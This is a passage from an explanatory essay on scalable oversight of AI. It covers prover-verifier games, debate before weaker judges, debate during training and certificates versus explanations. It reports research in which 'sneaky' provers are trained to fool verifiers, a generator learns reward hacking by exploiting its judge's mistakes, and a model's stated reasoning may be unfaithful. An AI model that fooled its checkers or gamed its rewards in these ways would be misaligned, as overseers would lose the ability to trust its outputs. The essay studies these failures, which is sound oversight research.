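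This counts against the idea that models automatically become clearer as they improve, but the study tests only part of the curve. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the clearest model in Olah's comparison and the network Karpathy competed against in 2014. The study therefore starts near human level and can't show whether clarity dipped before that. A flat or slightly falling line from that point on is compatible with Olah's curve and with several others. The test also looked at single units, so it would miss any concept that a network spreads over many of them.

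The evidence on language models is more indirect. Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and says larger models are more complicated still. But having more concepts doesn't make each one less clear.

Researchers have also measured how hard it is to check what language models produce, as distinct from reading their internals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two such studies. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but that they were also better critics. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. In all four, the overseer succeeded less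 often as the system it watched grew stronger. So oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens, though stronger models can help with it.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

People can train a strong model to produce work that is easy to check, instead of reading its internals. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this aim, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. As the model's training went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

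Their alternative uses a strong model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's rating of solution *z* to problem *x*, where 1 means "certainly correct" and 0 means "certainly wrong". The ideal has two conditions:

- Completeness: for every problem, the prover gives a correct solution and the verifier rates it 1.
- Soundness: the verifier gives 0 to every incorrect solution, even one from a similar prover that is trying to fool it.

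A verifier must accept good solutions and reject bad ones. Meeting only one of these conditions is useless, because a verifier can do that by accepting everything or rejecting everything. With real neural networks, researchers can satisfy both conditions only approximately.

The training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
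2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with fresh copies of both models.

As the rounds went on, sneaky provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more correctly. The researchers were surprised that training the prover to suit a small model also made its solutions easier for people to check, since nobody had trained it on human judgements.

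The method worked with verifiers trained using between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable with a much smaller verifier, which may have been unable to check the work. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

Provers trained to produce checkable work were less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracy of about 60% for the prover trained to be checkable and 80% for the one trained only to be correct. A company that sells a model for its answers would be reluctant to give up 20 percentage points.

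Kim and Lee avoid the loss by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to find the right answer. The translator must then rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. In their test the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the older method scored 22.3%. The translations also looked shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check them more easily.

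They call the translator "faithful" when its answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8% of the time on new problems. Matching the answer is a much weaker standard than a faithful explanation has to meet, because the translator can write any argument that reaches the same answer. A reader may therefore learn that the answer is right without learning how the solver found it.

All of this training used problems with known answers. The people who judged the solutions could presumably have solved most of the problems if they'd had more than 45 seconds. A time limit is a reasonable stand-in for a gap in ability, but judges who can't do the mathematics at all are in a worse position than judges who are short of time.

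### Debate before a less informed judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a different method in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when a skilled opponent is looking for flaws. The judge then only has to follow the argument, which should be easier than finding the answer.

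*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it to a judge who couldn't read it. Software marked each quotation as genuine only if it matched the text. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

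| Judge's accuracy | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after hearing from one adviser. Extra persuasive skill helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than the wrong one. A lone adviser has no opponent, so extra skill mostly helped advisers who were wrong. This result also matters for the persuasive explanations in earlier sections, because a system that explains its own answer is a lone adviser too.

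Human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. After debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and on those they were right 94% of the time. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and investigate the rest. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference.

The judges in this experiment lacked information, but they could understand the right passage of a story if they read it. A person who sees the decisive step of an advanced proof may still not understand it. Khan and colleagues also expect that without the checked quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

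Elasky and colleagues removed the difference in information by showing the judges, all language models, the whole programming or logic problem and a stronger model's answer. The judges had to decide whether the answer was correct. In the debate condition, a critic also assessed the answer. Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

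Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs of critic and judge are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition closely fits Fok and Weld's theory of verification. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can run the program on that input. In the pairs where debate worked, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so an overseer may not need a full debate.

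### Debate in training, and with human judges

Developers could also use debate while they train a model, so that it earns reward for answers that survive criticism. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. One model acted as both the generator, which solved a problem, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes went to the generator, it earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

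Without a critic, the generator's reward eventually kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. The best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

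The stability matters more than the two extra points. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at that moment.

But debate isn't safe by default. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic came to win almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Because the critic was rewarded for objecting, it stopped acting as a neutral adviser even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Mathematics also has definite answers, unlike many of the tasks people would most want this kind of help with.

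The most recent test with people is less impressive than it first looks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had participants choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (*p* = 0.028). It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser.

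The people who read debates started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two options, so some of their improvement could have come from abandoning their first answer. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size, a final difference of 9 points between debate and a single adviser could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that change was not significant (*p* = 1.0). Combining several people's votes, weighted by each person's confidence, gave a better result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

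Debate didn't consistently help weaker language models acting as judges. In one setting it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with a cheap model can't assume that debate will help the model in the same way.

Debate may also be the wrong format for some judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has two advisers work through their disagreement step by step and present a shared conclusion. This did 6.3% better than debate on average with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. Weak judges seem to find an agreed argument easier to follow. But the two advisers can agree on a mistake, leaving no opponent to point it out to the judge.

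### Certificates and explanations

A certificate lets someone confirm that an answer is right. An explanation of why it is right gives them an idea they can use again. The difference is easy to see with a small sum. Suppose a system states that 8,051 is not a prime number:

| | What the system provides | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 83 × 97 = 8,051 | Confirm the answer by multiplying |
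| Explanation of why it is right | 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) | Look for the same pattern in other numbers |
| Account of how the system found it | It tried dividing by each prime in turn until it reached 83 | Predict that it will be slow when both factors are large |

The certificate is for oversight, the explanation is for teaching, and the account of the system's method is for debugging and audits. As with a path drawn through a maze, the certificate's source doesn't matter, so it doesn't have to resemble anything the system did. The account is useful only if it is faithful, but a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the reasoning that produced its answer.

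Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets people verify a solution, from explainability, which describes how the model reasoned, whether or not it reasoned well. They note that a system can have either without the other, and argue that correctness is more important when the stakes are high. The Navier–Stokes proof is an extreme case, since a computer has certified the theorem but mathematicians have learned very little from the proof.

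Certificates suit strong systems because checking an answer can stay easy while finding it gets harder. A computer can check the proposed factors of a large number almost instantly by multiplying them, even when nobody could have found those factors without help. If every important question had a certificate like this, people could use systems far beyond their own ability without understanding them.

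Most answers can't be confirmed by a short calculation, such as the claim that a company should enter a new market or that a billion lines of code do nothing harmful. For these, a debate or a trained verifier provides evidence that may be strong but is not conclusive. Proof and evidence can also be combined. In Khan and colleagues' debates, checking a quotation proves that the story contains those words, but the judge still has to decide what they imply.

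A certificate also covers only the statement it certifies. In the vault, proof that the camera's footage is authentic would not prove that the diamond is still there, which is what the owner wants to know. A system that gives a thousand certified answers may still behave badly on a task where certificates aren't available. People who give such a system long projects, with thousands of small decisions that nobody will check, need evidence about what it is likely to do next. Certificates can't supply that, so Amodei's case for looking inside a system still applies when people can verify its individual answers.
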